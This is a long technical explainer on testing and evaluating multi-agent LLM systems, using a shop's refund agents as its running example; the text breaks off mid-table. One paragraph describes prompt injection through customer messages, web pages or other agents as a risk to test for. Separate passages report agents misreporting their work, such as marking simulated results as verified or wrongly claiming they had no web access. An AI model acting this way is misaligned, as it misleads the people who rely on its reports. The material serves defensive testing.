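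A schema check can also miss changes in how a system encodes its data. Shadab and Salado warn that an AI component may appear to work well with data in a new encoding and still behave unexpectedly. If the shop switches from day-first to month-first dates, "03/04" still passes the schema check but now means 4 March instead of 3 April. The contract should therefore include a check that compares the date on the form with the one in the order record.

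### Tests that a handoff preserves required facts

To test the policy-lookup agent's summaries, staff first mark every fact that a decision needs. The assertion for the kettle is:

> The summary states the full refund, the 30-day limit and the exception for replacements.

A tester can give a grader, either a person or a model, only the summary and ask questions such as "Can a customer who has received a replacement get a refund?" The grader can also answer that the summary doesn't say. The test passes if the answers match those that staff gave from the full rule. This is better than searching for the word "replacement", because a summary could include the word but wrongly state that the refund applies whether or not the shop has sent a replacement.

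This test catches the lost exception. Small losses add up when a decision depends on several facts. If each summary has an independent 98% chance of keeping each of three facts, the chance that all three remain after two successive summaries is only about 89% (0.98⁶).

The test misses facts that nobody marked and facts that the decision agent receives but doesn't use. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that a fact could appear in a message between agents and still never reach the matching field in either agent's records. The shop therefore also needs to test that the decision agent refuses the refund when the summary contains the exception and the order record shows a replacement. This second test only makes sense if the decision agent can see the order record or the form has a field for replacements.

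Testers can find where a fact disappears by scoring each stage only on cases that were still correct when they reached it. Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation* (2025) describes this approach for a system that sends each question to one or more specialist agents. The team scored document retrieval and answers only for questions that had gone to the right agents, so that misrouted questions didn't lower a specialist's score. Analyzing the errors helped the team raise routing accuracy from the 70% range to the high 80s.

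In the refund system, testers would first check whether the search returned the full rule, then score the summary only in cases where it did. They would also need to give the decision agent a separate set of faulty summaries, because testing it only on correct ones wouldn't show how it handles faulty ones.

### Property-based and metamorphic tests

A request to an agent may have several acceptable answers, so comparing the agent's output with a single expected answer can reject good responses. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) suggests building on two established techniques that check relationships instead of exact outputs.

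A property-based test generates many inputs and checks a statement that should be true for all of them:

> The shop never pays a refund on an order for which it has sent a replacement.

Testers could generate 90 requests by combining five reasons for a refund, three delivery dates (1, 30 and 31 days ago), three prices, and orders with and without a replacement. The lost exception affects only damaged goods that arrived within 30 days and that the shop has replaced, so just six of the 90 requests could expose it. If the testers left out orders with replacements, the property would always pass. It would also pass if the system refused every request, so testers need another property, such as "every valid claim for damaged goods within 30 days ends in a refund".

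A metamorphic test changes an input and checks how the output changes. This is useful when testers don't know the correct answer but know how it should differ between two versions. Three assertions for the refund system are:

- Rewording the complaint without changing its facts does not change the refund.
- Moving the delivery date from 29 to 31 days ago turns an approval into a refusal.
- Adding a replacement to the order record turns an approval into a refusal.

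The third assertion catches the lost exception, because the system pays $40 in both cases. The first misses it, since the system makes the same mistake however the customer words the complaint. Metamorphic tests can miss an error that affects both versions equally. They can also raise false alarms unless testers first measure how often decisions vary between identical requests.

### Fuzzing tools and chains of tools

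Fuzzing sends a program many unusual or malformed inputs to find those it handles badly. Huo and colleagues name two projects that adapt this method to agents: ToolFuzz, which tests individual tools, and ChainFuzzer, which tests workflows that use several tools. For a test copy of the payments tool that moves no real money, the assertion could be:

> Each call either makes one payment of exactly the requested amount, or returns an error and makes no payment.

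Testers could send amounts of 0, −40 and 40.005, leave out the order number, or use one that belongs to someone else. They should also try placeholders, because Wang and colleagues found runs in which an agent passed text such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool instead of a real key, and the tool reported success. An agent that receives a false success message has little reason to try again.

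In a chain of tools, one tool's valid output can be a bad input for the next. Suppose the intake agent searches for the customer's order and finds two kettles. If it takes the first result, the payments tool may refund the undamaged one. Fuzzing the chain means varying the search results, for example by returning no orders, two similar orders or only part of a record. The test checks that the payments tool receives an order number only if the customer's message and the search results together identify one order.

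Fuzzing is good at finding inputs that a developer didn't anticipate, but it misses tool calls that run correctly and should never have happened. The $40 payment for the replaced kettle satisfies the payments tool's assertion because the tool correctly carried out the agent's request.

### Injected delays, omissions and contradictions

Testers can also inject faults and check how the system responds. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, contrasts MAST, which records what breaks, with MAS-FIRE, a project that injects faults to find out. The architecture comparison in the previous section planted errors to estimate how far they spread, but here each injected fault has a condition the system must meet to pass.

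| Injected fault | Assertion | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delay: the payments tool sends $40, but its confirmation arrives after the checking agent has stopped waiting | The customer receives exactly $40, even if the agent calls the tool again | How the system handles delays elsewhere |
| Omission: testers delete the replacement exception from the summary | The system makes no payment and returns the case or passes it to staff | How often the policy-lookup agent makes this mistake |
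| Contradiction: the form says the kettle arrived 10 days ago, but the order record says 40 | The system makes no payment until an agent or a member of staff has confirmed the date | Whether the agents would notice a less obvious contradiction |

The refund system as described fails the omission test whenever the exception appears only in the summary, because the checking agent has no direct access to the refund rules.

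Contradictions deserve particular attention because agents often don't use the evidence they have. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs an agent had it in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent can likewise mention a contradiction and still issue a refund, so the refund test should check the payment itself.

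Delays can also lead agents to act on incomplete information. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' system, an agent that waited too long for a reply received a notice rather than an error, and lead agents then often submitted their work with requests still unanswered. To test for this, the shop can hold back the policy summary and check that the decision agent waits or passes the case to staff rather than deciding without it.

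AWS recommends testing for coordination failures such as lost messages, handoff timeouts and deadlocks, in which agents wait for each other indefinitely. It also recommends turning known failures into tests that run automatically after every change. Few projects seem to do much of this testing. According to Huo and colleagues, only about 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects concern requirements such as security, performance and resilience, and most of those focus on security.

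### Controlling the order of concurrent runs

In the earlier example of two runs that share a case file, the runs' steps can occur in six orders. In four of them, both runs check the file before either records a refund, so the customer receives $80 instead of $40.

Sending two requests at the same moment may not reveal this fault, because one run may happen to finish first. Testers can instead use a version of the case file that pauses every read and write until the test software releases it. They can then force each of the six orders and assert:

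> After both runs finish, the customer has received $40 in total, and the case file records one refund.

This finds the fault every time, but the number of orders grows quickly. Three requests that each read and write once can run in 90 orders, and two requests with four operations each can run in 70. Some orders are equivalent. Swapping two consecutive reads changes nothing, for example, so only four of the original six orders need separate tests.

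The test misses conflicts that don't pass through the case file, such as two agents sending messages to the same member of staff. Language models also complicate the test because an agent may read the file once in one run and twice in the next. Testers can replace the models with fixed responses so that only the order varies. This shows whether the software handles each order safely, but not how the real agents would respond to an unexpected entry in the file.

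### What protocols leave unchecked

Standard protocols such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent remove some faults by standardising the format of messages. Cemri and colleagues point out that these protocols do not standardise the content. Two agents can therefore follow a protocol correctly and still misunderstand each other.

| What the protocol specifies | What the shop still has to test |
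|---|---|
| A tool's name, description and input fields (Model Context Protocol) | Whether the description matches what the tool does, including its units |
| How a tool reports an error (Model Context Protocol) | Whether a success message means that the customer received one payment |
| A card that describes an agent (Agent2Agent) | Whether the agent can do what the card claims |
| The state of a task, such as "completed" (Agent2Agent) | Whether the result satisfies every condition the sender set |

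Shekkizhar and colleagues found problems of this kind when agents communicated through a set of Model Context Protocol tools. One agent could fetch web pages with shell scripts, but told others that it had no web access because its usual browser tool was unavailable. Whether agents contacted each other at all depended heavily on how the task was worded and how the directory described the other agents. An inaccurate description can therefore prevent an exchange, in which case testers have no faulty message to find.

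The same study found that the protocol did not reconcile what two agents believed or recorded. Agents on opposite sides of a contract could submit different terms after apparently agreeing. Agents that succeeded sometimes confirmed the exact terms with each other before submitting. The shop can test for such mismatches by checking that the decision, the case file and the bank record all contain the same amount.

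Tool descriptions need their own tests because a model uses them to decide which tool to call and what to send. Huo and colleagues call for substitute tools that reproduce both a tool's behaviour and its description's effect on an agent's reasoning. For example, testers could give the checking agent a substitute payments tool whose description asks for cents, and assert that the agent sends 4000 for a $40 refund. If it sends 40, it has probably assumed dollars without using the description. This test doesn't show that the real tool's description is accurate, so testers also have to send 4000 to a test copy of that tool and confirm that it would refund $40.

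A correctly formatted message can also contain instructions meant to make the receiving agent do something its operator doesn't want. These instructions may come from a customer, a web page or another company's agent. Testers can put harmless instructions in such content and check that the refund amount and receiving account depend only on the order record and the refund rules. A pass shows only that the system resisted the instructions they tried. The shop can limit the damage from other attacks by having the payments tool send refunds only to the original payment method, whatever account the agent requests.

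## How does unpredictable component behaviour complicate testing?

Suppose the shop sends the cracked-kettle request through the refund system ten times. Nine runs end with a $40 refund, and in the other the decision agent refuses. A tester who ran the request only once could have recorded either result. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged software. They usually treat flakiness as a defect to remove, but with agents some variation is normal. Huo and colleagues point out that a tester who sees a failure may not know whether it came from a real defect, the model's random choices, the environment or some combination.

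### Sources of variation

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random, a step called sampling. Sampling is the best-known source of variation, but there are at least five others.

| Source | Example in the refund system | What testers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The policy-lookup agent writes "refundable" in one run and "normally refundable" in the next | Repeat the run |
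| Numerical effects of serving | A busy server adds the same numbers in a different order, and the model picks another word | Repeat the run at different times |
| Changing environment | The order database is slow and a search times out | Use simulated tools with fixed replies |
| Message timing | Two runs read the case file before either records its refund | Force each order of reads and writes |
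| Silent model updates | The supplier changes the model but keeps its name | Repeat a fixed set of requests every day |
| Variable graders | A grading model passes a refund decision once and fails it the next time | Grade the same traces several times |

Controlling the environment removes only part of the variation. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses ten simulated tools that behave deterministically, so any remaining differences come from the model. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software and resets it to the same state before each run, but one task's score still ranged from 0 to 0.679. Tests on live websites are still useful, but *UniACE* (2026) advises treating their results as properties of the model, framework and environment together.

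There is less evidence about message timing. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists race conditions and mismatched versions among the risks, but doesn't measure how often they occur. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) examines two frameworks, LangGraph and Letta, which refresh the shared state when an agent generates its output. This prevents one kind of error, where an agent acts on information that another agent has since changed. A framework that kept an older copy while the model was working could still allow this error.

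Graders vary too, and scores usually change more when a different model does the grading than when the same model grades again. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports that the variance between different grading models was about 13 times the variance of one model grading twice. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that scores on a test of therapy conversations varied more between graders than between scenarios or repeated outputs. If the shop grades two versions with the same model, the grader's strictness won't affect the comparison as long as it is equal for both, but a preference for one version's writing style will.

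### Why temperature zero does not make runs identical

Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same input always produces the same output.

In practice, the token scores themselves can change slightly between runs. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding 0.004 again still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, which brings the total to 1.01 after rounding. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) attributes these differences to the changing order of parallel additions, differences in hardware and rounding errors that build up through a model's layers. Servers also process several customers'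 requests in one batch, and the batch can affect how the server divides the calculation. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their ranking.

Once one token differs, the model works from a different text for the rest of the run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) describe two runs at temperature zero on a task to repair Django, a library for building websites. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one agent planned to "search for" a piece of code, while the other planned to "check" the source. The first tool call in one run searched a single file, and in the other it searched a whole directory. The agents therefore received different results, and only the one with the broader search repaired the fault.

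A changed word in one agent's output likewise gives the next agent a different input.

### How much scores vary between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation in six coding agents, each of which combined one of three models with one of two harnesses. They ran each agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the temperature its developers recommend, for a total of 60,000 runs.

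For a given agent and temperature, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B in one harness scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. If a developer had run this agent once before a change and once after, a three-point improvement could easily have been due to chance.

Temperature zero did not reduce the spread for any of the six agents, and it increased the spread for some. It did make runs diverge later. With the DeepSWE model in the simpler harness, two runs typically diverged at token 5 at the normal temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero. However, DeepSWE's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero, while another model, Devstral-2, scored about 64% in that harness at either temperature. The shop should test its agents at the temperature it uses in operation, because a test at zero may measure a noticeably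 better or worse system.

Two runs can also have similar total scores but succeed on different tasks, as *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) found for web agents. So a stable average score doesn't guarantee that a customer would get the same decision twice.

### Success at least once and success every time

Two measures describe what happens when an agent attempts the same task several times. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

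pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

If each run has an 80% chance of success, pass@5 is about 99.97% and pass^5 is about 33%. Pass@*k* is useful when someone can recognise and keep a good result, as a programmer can by running tests on five attempted repairs. The refund system pays the customer after one run, so pass^*k* is more relevant to it. In *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) also consider pass^*k* the better measure of consistency for critical uses.

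These formulas apply to a single task and give wrong results when used with an average over many tasks. DeepSWE solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per run in the second harness. From that average, the formulas would predict a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%, but Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9% and 15.5%. The agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so its results on a given task vary less between runs than the average suggests.

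To estimate the measures correctly, testers calculate them for each task and then take the average. If *c* of a task's *m* runs succeeded, the estimate of pass^*k* is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *m*. If eight of ten runs succeeded, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimated chance that five runs all succeed is 22%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power would give 33%. That method overestimates on average because the 80% is uncertain. For pass@*k*, testers count the groups with no successes and subtract their share from 1.

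Recent models, too, can solve many more tasks at least once than they solve in every run. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 34 hard planning and optimisation tasks three times each. It solved 11 tasks at least once, but only one in all three runs.

### Intraclass correlation

Two systems with the same average can differ greatly in consistency. Both of these invented refund systems are right 80% of the time:

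| | Behaviour | Intraclass correlation | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Always right on 80% of requests and always wrong on the rest | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| System B | Right 80% of the time on every request | 0 | 99.97% | 33% |

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks' average scores and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. Developers can investigate system A by looking for what the failed requests have in common. In system B, every request fails occasionally, so they have to look for what differs between runs.

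In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the ICC on two benchmarks, with 64 runs per question in most tests. GAIA questions require reasoning and tools, and FRAMES questions require combining facts from several documents. The table shows some of their results for models with web search. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the chance that exactly one of two runs on the same question is right.

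| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, hardest questions | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| GAIA, hardest questions | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 13% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 18% |

On GAIA, GPT-5's runs on the same question disagreed about twice as often as GPT-4o's, although Mustahsan and colleagues interpret GPT-5's higher ICC as a gain in consistency. GPT-4o's runs agreed because it nearly always failed, and its ICC was low because its results differed little between questions. A developer replacing one agent in a system should therefore look at the within-question variance (σ_w²) as well as the ICC. These results also include some variation from the grader, a model whose consistency the researchers did not check.

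### Variation in systems of several agents

Neither Bjarnason and colleagues nor Mustahsan and colleagues tested systems in which agents pass work to one another. A few other studies did, and they also found differences between runs.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a chain of agents that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. Some agents run after the ranking and can't change it. When the developers removed these later agents one at a time and reran the whole system on 624 patients, the share of patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points, because the diagnosing agent produced different scores on each run. Someone who didn't know how the system worked might have concluded that one of the later agents was harming the diagnoses.

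*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) ran a multi-agent system three times on 100 database tasks with each of three models. The standard deviation of the total score ranged from 1.2 to 3.2 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93 tasks had the same outcome in all three runs, compared with 78 or 79 for the other two models. The choice of model can therefore affect consistency even when the agents are arranged in the same way.

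Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026), in *ARIA*, used four agents to test the touchscreen software in cars. When the researchers repeated some of the tests, results varied more for complex tasks, but the agents detected a known fault every time. This was a small trial at one manufacturer.

Discussions between models can also be unstable. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) found that small changes could lead committees of models to different decisions, and that deterministic execution alone did not prevent this. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), conversations differed between runs even at temperature zero, and two models' conversations differed more at zero than at some higher temperatures. However, the agents had new names in each run, so their inputs were not identical.

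These studies show that variation persists in multi-agent systems, but it's still unclear whether adding an agent to a chain usually increases it. A checking agent could make outcomes more consistent by catching occasional mistakes, or less consistent by objecting at random.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the current refund system is right on 80% of requests, and the shop wants to know whether a new version reaches 85%. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of runs for each version is

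*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. The shop therefore needs about 900 runs per version. With 200 runs each, it would detect the improvement only about a quarter of the time.

This calculation assumes that each run uses a different request. If the shop instead runs 90 requests ten times each, and the ICC is 0.5, the 900 runs provide about as much information about its requests in general as 164 runs on separate requests. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend testing more tasks before adding repeats. In their example, where results vary much more between tasks than between runs of the same task, 100 tasks with four runs each have a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

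Testers still need some repeated runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that testers can't separate random variation from a system's particular strengths and weaknesses if they run each case only once. In a study of agent leaderboards, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes about 33% of the variance to tasks, 26% to the choice of benchmark and 24% to unexplained differences. Adding more tasks from one benchmark wouldn't remove the variation between benchmarks.

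Testing both versions on the same requests, as in the earlier comparison of the chain with a single agent, reduces the number of runs needed to detect an improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement on their 500 tasks takes about nine full runs of the benchmark per version, or 4,500 attempts. Detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts. These figures apply only to those 500 tasks, so an improvement detected this way may not also appear on new ones.

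### Estimating each component's share

Testers can find out which agent causes the variation by recording one agent's outputs and running the next agent several times on each one. For the customer who asks for a refund after receiving a replacement kettle, suppose the policy-lookup agent includes the exception for replacements in 70% of its summaries. Suppose also that the decision agent wrongly approves the refund 10% of the time when the summary includes the exception, and 90% of the time when it doesn't.

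The total variance divides into two parts. Let *Y* be 1 if the decision agent approves the refund and 0 if it refuses, and let *S* be the summary:

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *S*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *S*)]

In the law of total variance, Var(E[*Y* | *S*]) measures how much the approval rate changes from one summary to another, and E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] measures the average variation when the summary stays the same. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses this law to separate the effects of test items, prompt wording and repeated runs.

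| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between summaries | 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.1)² | 0.134 | 60% |
| The decision agent, given the same summary | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.090 | 40% |
| Total | 0.34 × 0.66 | 0.224 | 100% |

To measure these shares, the shop could save 50 summaries and run the decision agent 20 times on each. Some of the variation between the 50 approval rates would come from the decision agent, because 20 runs give only a rough estimate of each rate. Testers can correct for this by subtracting 0.090/20, or 0.0045, from the variance of the approval rates. Without the correction, a small number of repeats makes the summaries seem more important than they are. The same effect may explain why GPT-4o's ICC on the hardest GAIA questions fell from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64.

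The 60% includes any variation from the intake agent, since the form it produces affects the summary. To separate the two agents' variation, testers would save several forms and run the policy-lookup agent repeatedly on each.

Evaluators can measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the grader by grading saved traces again. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) did this three times for two models and found standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. When it reran both the agent and the grader three times, the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70. For the second model, scores appeared to vary more when only the grading was repeated. However, three repeats are too few to separate the two sources of variance reliably, and the models' settings may also have differed between the two tests.

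### What recorded outputs hide

A recorded output stays the same when another component changes. Suppose the checking agent objected to a refusal, and testers saved that objection. If a new decision agent offers a partial refund instead, the saved objection no longer applies. Testers can use the recording up to the new decision, but then they have to run the checking agent again.

Testing with only one recording can hide most of the mistakes. If testers save a summary that includes the exception, the decision agent makes a mistake in 10% of runs. When the whole system runs, the rate is 34%, because the summary often leaves the exception out.

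The shares can also change when the shop replaces another component. If a new decision agent reads the full refund rules itself, differences between the policy-lookup agent's summaries may hardly affect its decisions, even though the summaries vary as much as before.

ARIA can replay recorded taps on a car's touchscreen without using the agents that chose them. An evaluating agent then judges the final screen. If the result changes after a software update, the cause is probably the update or the evaluating agent, because the taps are the same. But the replay doesn't show whether the other agents could navigate a redesigned menu.

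Another approach is to compare the traces of ordinary runs. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) tested an agent that answers questions about product documentation, running it ten times on each of 739 questions. The agent found the right page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. When two runs gave different answers, the researchers identified the first step where their traces differed.

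| First difference between the runs | Share of pairs with different answers |
|---|---|
| Searches for documents | 43.9% |
| Writing the answer, after the same searches | 18.0% |
| Reasoning | 17.0% |
| Number of steps | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The most common specific difference was the number of searches the agent started at once in the first round, which accounted for 20.1% of the pairs. The first difference is not necessarily the cause, since one extra search might return nothing useful and a later step might change the answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing this by fixing the number of searches and seeing whether the answers become more consistent, but they haven't tried it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, propose a statistical model that estimates from traces how variation passes from one stage to the next.

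### Regression tests

A regression test checks whether a change has made a system worse. In conventional software, the new version often has to produce exactly the same output as the old one. For agents, the test has to compare success rates.

*AgentAssay* adds a third result, "inconclusive", for when there are too few runs to decide. Suppose the shop requires the refund system to be right on at least 80% of its test requests. The shop can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the success rate and compare the whole interval with 80%.

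| Correct runs | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 of 100 | 86% | 78–91% | Inconclusive |
| 344 of 400 | 86% | 82–89% | Pass |
| 65 of 100 | 65% | 55–74% | Fail |

The shop shouldn't keep adding runs until the interval falls on the side it wants, because repeated checking increases the chance of a wrong conclusion. Sequential tests use stricter rules that allow for repeated checks, and they can stop early if the evidence is clear. *AgentAssay* reports that one such test reduced the number of runs by 78%, but it is a single-author report on the author's own tool.

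Retrying failed tests can also hide a regression. A test that passes if any of three attempts succeeds measures pass@3, so a system whose success rate falls from 90% to 60% would still pass 94% of the time. Running many tests, on the other hand, makes false alarms more likely. If each of 50 independent tests has a 5% chance of failing when nothing is wrong, there is a 92% chance that at least one will fail.

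Cost limits how often developers can run such tests. According to *AgentAssay*, detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 per run, one check of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The tool can reduce this cost by comparing features of the traces, such as which tools the agents used. In its tests, this method had 86% power to detect changes that pass/fail results missed entirely. But a change in behaviour may be harmless, so someone still has to check whether the results have become worse.

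If a fault occurs in 2% of runs on a particular request, the system has an 82% chance of passing ten runs in a row even if the fault hasn't been repaired. After attempting a repair, developers would need about 150 successful runs in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate had fallen below 2%.

### Version drift

Test results can become outdated even if the shop changes nothing, because the supplier may update a model or the agents may store information that affects later decisions. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, note that an agent with memory is no longer the same system a week after its test. They recommend setting conditions under which test results expire and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the shop, results could expire when a model or refund rule changes, or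 after a month.

The shop can also run 20 fixed requests every day. Suppose it knows from earlier tests that the system gets 90% of them right. Detecting a drop to 80% with 80% power takes about 85 runs, or just over four days. If accuracy on real requests dropped by the same amount, a system handling 1,000 requests a day would make more than 400 additional mistakes in that time. Detecting a drop to 70% would take only about 24 runs.

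A lower score doesn't necessarily mean the agents have become worse, because the grading model may have changed too. To check, the shop can save some old traces and grade them again. If the grades have changed, the grader is at least partly responsible.

### Rare and severe failures

If 300 independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 1% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. For a shop that handles 1,000 requests a day, that could mean ten failures daily. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 failure-free runs, which would cost $3,600 at 12 cents per run or $150,000 at $5 per run.

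Testers can learn more by concentrating on situations where a serious failure is likely. Suppose 2% of refund requests concern orders for which the shop has already sent a replacement. A random sample of 300 requests would include only about six of these. If the shop instead tests 300 requests of this kind and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate in this group is below 1%. Such failures would then affect less than 0.02% of all requests. This method works only for dangers that someone has thought of, and only if the test requests resemble real ones.

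A success rate also doesn't measure the size of each mistake. Suppose version A wrongly pays $40 on 2% of requests, and version B wrongly pays $4,000 on 0.1%. In a test of 300 requests, version A would make about six mistakes, while version B would have a 74% chance of making none. Version B would look better, but it would lose $4,000 per 1,000 requests on average, compared with $800 for version A.

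## How well can a failure be traced to a component from the system's records?

Automated methods can often identify the agent responsible for a failed run from its trace, but they find the exact step much less often, partly because researchers disagree about which step counts as responsible. Researchers call the task of locating the responsible component and step "failure attribution". It differs from MAST labeling, which describes the kind of mistake.

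### Two definitions of the responsible step

Suppose a customer's $40 kettle arrived cracked, and the customer asks for a refund 40 days after delivery. The shop allows refunds within 30 days, but last year it allowed 60. The shop has given the checking agent its own access to the refund rules.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The intake agent fills in the form correctly |
| 2 | The policy-lookup agent retrieves last year's rule |
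| 3 | The policy-lookup agent writes a summary with a 60-day limit |
| 4 | The decision agent approves $40 |
| 5 | The checking agent opens the current rules, which give 30 days |
| 6 | The checking agent accepts the decision anyway |
| 7 | The payments tool sends $40 |

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ be the same run after someone corrects agent *i*'s mistake at step *t*. The candidates are

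*C*(τ) = {(*i*, *t*) : *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0}

and the decisive error is the candidate with the smallest *t*. If the policy-lookup agent had retrieved the current rule, the decision agent would have refused the refund, so the decisive error is at step 2.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the first step after which failure is inevitable. They would blame the checking agent because it could still have stopped the refund at step 6. In their own example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it two steps later. They blame the verifier because its job was to detect such errors.

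The choice of definition affects what the shop repairs. If it blames step 2, it would repair the search tool or the store of old rules, and if it blames step 6, it would repair the checking agent's instructions. The shop may well want to repair both, so it could record both steps. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *LongRCA Bench* that a benchmark called *Failure as a Process* does something similar, separately marking the decisive error, the point after which runs no longer recover in practice, and the first visible sign of trouble.

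Both definitions are hard to apply literally. Agents behave unpredictably, so an agent might notice the mistake at any point before the payment, and failure is strictly inevitable only at step 7. The decisive-error definition allows later actions to change after the correction, but someone has to judge how much they would change. If the annotator also corrects every later mistake, correcting a harmless slip at step 1 would seem to rescue the run.

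### The first benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and named the dataset Who&When. Of these logs, 126 come from systems assembled by software and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and step in each log, which took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log. At that rate, a shop with ten failed refunds a day would need four and a half hours of labelling daily.

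The researchers then tested three ways of using a language model, in most cases GPT-4o, to find the same answers:

- **Whole log at once:** the model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

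Reading the whole log was the best method for finding the agent responsible for a failure, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step was best for finding the step responsible, but its average accuracy was 14.2%, only slightly better than the 11.6% expected from choosing a step at random. Reading the whole log found the step 8.7% of the time, which is worse than chance. These averages cover short and long logs, with and without access to the task's correct answer.

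Zhang, Yin and colleagues also combined two of the methods. The model first read the whole log to choose an agent, then went through only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy on the long logs from 7.9% to 12.3%, but it also increased token use from 88,000 to about 149,000 per log.

A rough location can still help a developer. On the long logs, the whole-log method picked a step within five of the correct one 43% of the time. All three methods identified which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual logs. The shop could use the total failures attributed to each agent to decide which agent to examine first. But if a method regularly attributes the policy-lookup agent's mistakes to the decision agent, collecting more logs won't correct the totals.

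### Results in 2026

Newer methods more often find the step that caused the failure in Who&When logs. The best-performing ones build a graph of how the steps depend on each other. They include *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and EMFA (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*). The percentages below are the share of logs in which each method found the exact step.

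| Method | Model | Given the correct answer? | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | No | 19.1% | 4.2% |
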